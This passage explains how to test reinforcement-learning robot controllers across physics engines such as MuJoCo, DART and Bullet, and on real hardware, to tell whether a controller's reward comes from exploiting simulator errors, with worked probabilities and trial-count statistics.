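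Their controllers trained with domain randomization did well on the two-legged walker, less well on HalfCheetah and failed on the hopper, even after some further training in MuJoCo. The walker and cheetah tests also added a delay, but the basic hopper test didn't. The researchers had varied the hopper's friction, restitution and other parameters during training, but doing so within one contact model evidently didn't prepare its controller for another.

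Yu and colleagues list three main differences between the engines. MuJoCo's contacts and joint limits are soft, while DART tries to enforce both exactly. MuJoCo can also add extra inertia at the joints to keep the simulation stable, which DART doesn't model. The extra inertia makes the simulated robot slightly different, so a controller that fails because of that difference hasn't necessarily exploited a simulator error.

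A controller can fail even when the physics stays the same. Reda and colleagues trained a walker in Bullet from nearly identical starting poses, and it scored about 2,459. When they started it from poses spread across the full range of its joints, it scored 10. A controller trained on those varied poses scored 585. The first controller had overfitted to its narrow range of starting poses. Running a controller in a second engine can cause the same kind of failure, because the robot may reach states that the controller rarely saw in training.

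A controller's failure in a second engine may be only weak evidence that it exploits an error in the first. Suppose 10% of controllers exploit an error, and 90% of those fail in the second engine. If half of the other controllers also fail, a failure raises the probability of exploitation from 10% to only 17%, while a pass lowers it to about 2%.

Three precautions make the test more informative:

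- Match the robot models first, including joint inertia, motor behaviour and delay.
- Choose engines with different approximations. Bullet and DART usually both limit friction separately along each axis, so they may share the same error on the diagonal.
- If the controller fails, change one feature of the original engine at a time and see which change removes the reward.

The second engine should also not be used to choose the controller. Yu and colleagues trained a family of controllers in DART, then used up to 30,000 simulation steps in MuJoCo to find the one with the highest reward. On the hopper, the chosen controller transferred better than one trained with randomization alone. But a controller chosen for its MuJoCo reward could be exploiting MuJoCo, so a team that uses this method needs a third engine or a real robot for the final check.

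### Testing on hardware

A real robot can't gain energy from a solver, so hardware is the final test of whether a behaviour works, but it is a poor way to find out why one fails. Tan and colleagues' first controller made the Minitaur robot fall immediately, and they attribute the main problems to the simulated motors and delay. Their improved gallop reached 1.34 m/s in simulation and 1.18 m/s on the robot, while the trot reached 0.50 m/s in simulation and 0.60 m/s on the robot.

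Choosing the controllers with the highest simulated rewards for hardware tests, as Tan and colleagues did, favours any that gain reward from a simulator error. Testing a few controllers with average rewards as well would show whether the top scorers' performance drops more than the others' on the real robot.

The number of trials should be large enough to support the claim. Abuelsamen found that only 70 of 113 papers on robot hands report how many trials they used to measure a success rate. If a controller succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 68% to 99%.

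A controller can also work on hardware even though it gained some energy in simulation that the motors didn't supply. Comparing the motor power of the real and simulated robots at the same speed can reveal this. If the real robot needs much more power, the simulator either underestimates losses such as joint friction or adds energy. The simulation's energy accounts can show which.
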